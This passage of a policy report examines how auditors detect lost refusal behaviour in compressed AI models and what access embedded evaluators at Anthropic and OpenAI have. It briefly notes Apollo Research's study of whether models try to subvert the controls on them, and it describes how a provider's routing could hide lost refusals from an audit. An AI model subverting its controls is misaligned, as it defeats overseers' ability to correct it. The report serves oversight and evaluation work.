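The wrong-dip test requires the most access of these tests and is the least directly related to refusals, but unlike a refusal test, it doesn't need a compressed copy of the model.

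### A test with replies from both versions

In a hypothetical example, an auditor sends 500 harmful requests to the original and compressed versions of a closed model. Both versions run with the same instructions, filters and software, and with random sampling turned off.

| | Compressed model refuses | Compressed model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original refuses | 405 | 45 |
| Original answers | 10 | 40 |

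The refusal rate falls from 90% to 83%, and the conditional flip rate is 45/450, or 10%. The two versions treated 55 requests differently, and 45 of those changed from refusal to answer. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this skewed towards answers would occur about once in a million tests. This gives the auditor clear evidence of lost refusals without access to weights or activations.

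The result depends on the auditor knowing which version produced each reply. Suppose the provider runs both versions behind the same address and sends only a fifth of requests to the compressed one. An auditor who believes every reply comes from the compressed model would see, on average, about 9 lost refusals and 2 new ones. The apparent flip rate would be 2%, and chance alone would make at least 9 of 11 changes lost refusals about 3% of the time. Customers whose requests reached the compressed version would still get answers to 10% of the requests the original refuses. If the provider sent all the auditor's requests to the original, the test would not detect any of this loss.

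An auditor can sometimes check which version of a model a service is running. The statistical comparison of hosts described earlier distinguished 4-bit services from the developer's own by sampling many replies. Auditors can run the original version of an open-weight model themselves as a reference, but for a closed model they depend on the provider to supply the original and identify it correctly. For closed models, access to deployment records may therefore be more useful than access to activations.

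### What evaluators can currently see

In October 2026, Anthropic gave employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. METR will publish its own assessments, which Anthropic can't veto, though it can require METR to remove certain narrow kinds of information. The published terms don't mention compressed versions of models. METR's access may be broad enough for its staff to ask what precision Anthropic serves its models at and to request a comparison, but they aren't required to.

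OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In November it named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive.

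The company's terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, give assessors access to resources such as saved copies of models, source code and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. The first assessments focus on models during training and internal use:

- Apollo Research is studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months.
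- Goodfire will analyse model internals, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers monitor and debug training.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning to date.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the company's own alignment tests.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) most clearly describes the limits on outside auditors' access. Transluce's staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, but it will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

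None of these published plans includes a comparison of a model before and after compression. Goodfire's work comes closest to the access that the wrong-dip requires, but its stated purpose is to improve training.

The timing of assessments may make such a comparison less likely. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that outside evaluators often tested only the final saved copy of a model shortly before its release. It argues that they should start earlier, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is still developing a model or using it internally. Compression often happens after that final copy exists, so starting earlier doesn't ensure that anyone tests the version customers receive. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends continuous assessment with reports at least every quarter, which would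 give evaluators regular chances to retest a service after its precision changed.

Evaluators inside a few leading companies won't see the compressed versions of open-weight models that hosts and repackagers make. Anyone can test the files that repackagers publish, but outsiders can test a host's private copy only through its service.

### Rules on retesting after compression

As of early December 2026, no law, standard or company policy appears to explicitly require anyone to repeat safety tests after compressing a model. Embedded evaluation has few settled rules. When Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, it wrote that there were no standards yet for what information embedded evaluators should have or how they should report their findings.

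More general rules might still apply. Seth and Sankarapu find that recent AI laws and frameworks typically call for documented risk management, traceable testing, incident reports and formal compliance assessments. A duty to test a model could extend to a compressed version that its developer sells. It is less clear who would have to test a copy that an unrelated company made from downloaded weights.

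Outside auditors are unlikely to learn about lost safety behaviour from incident reports. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI models, requires their developers to report "critical safety incidents". Goyal and colleagues describe the definition as narrow, limited to death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. If their description is right, a developer wouldn't have to report it when its own tests showed that a 4-bit version of a model refused a tenth fewer requests than the original.
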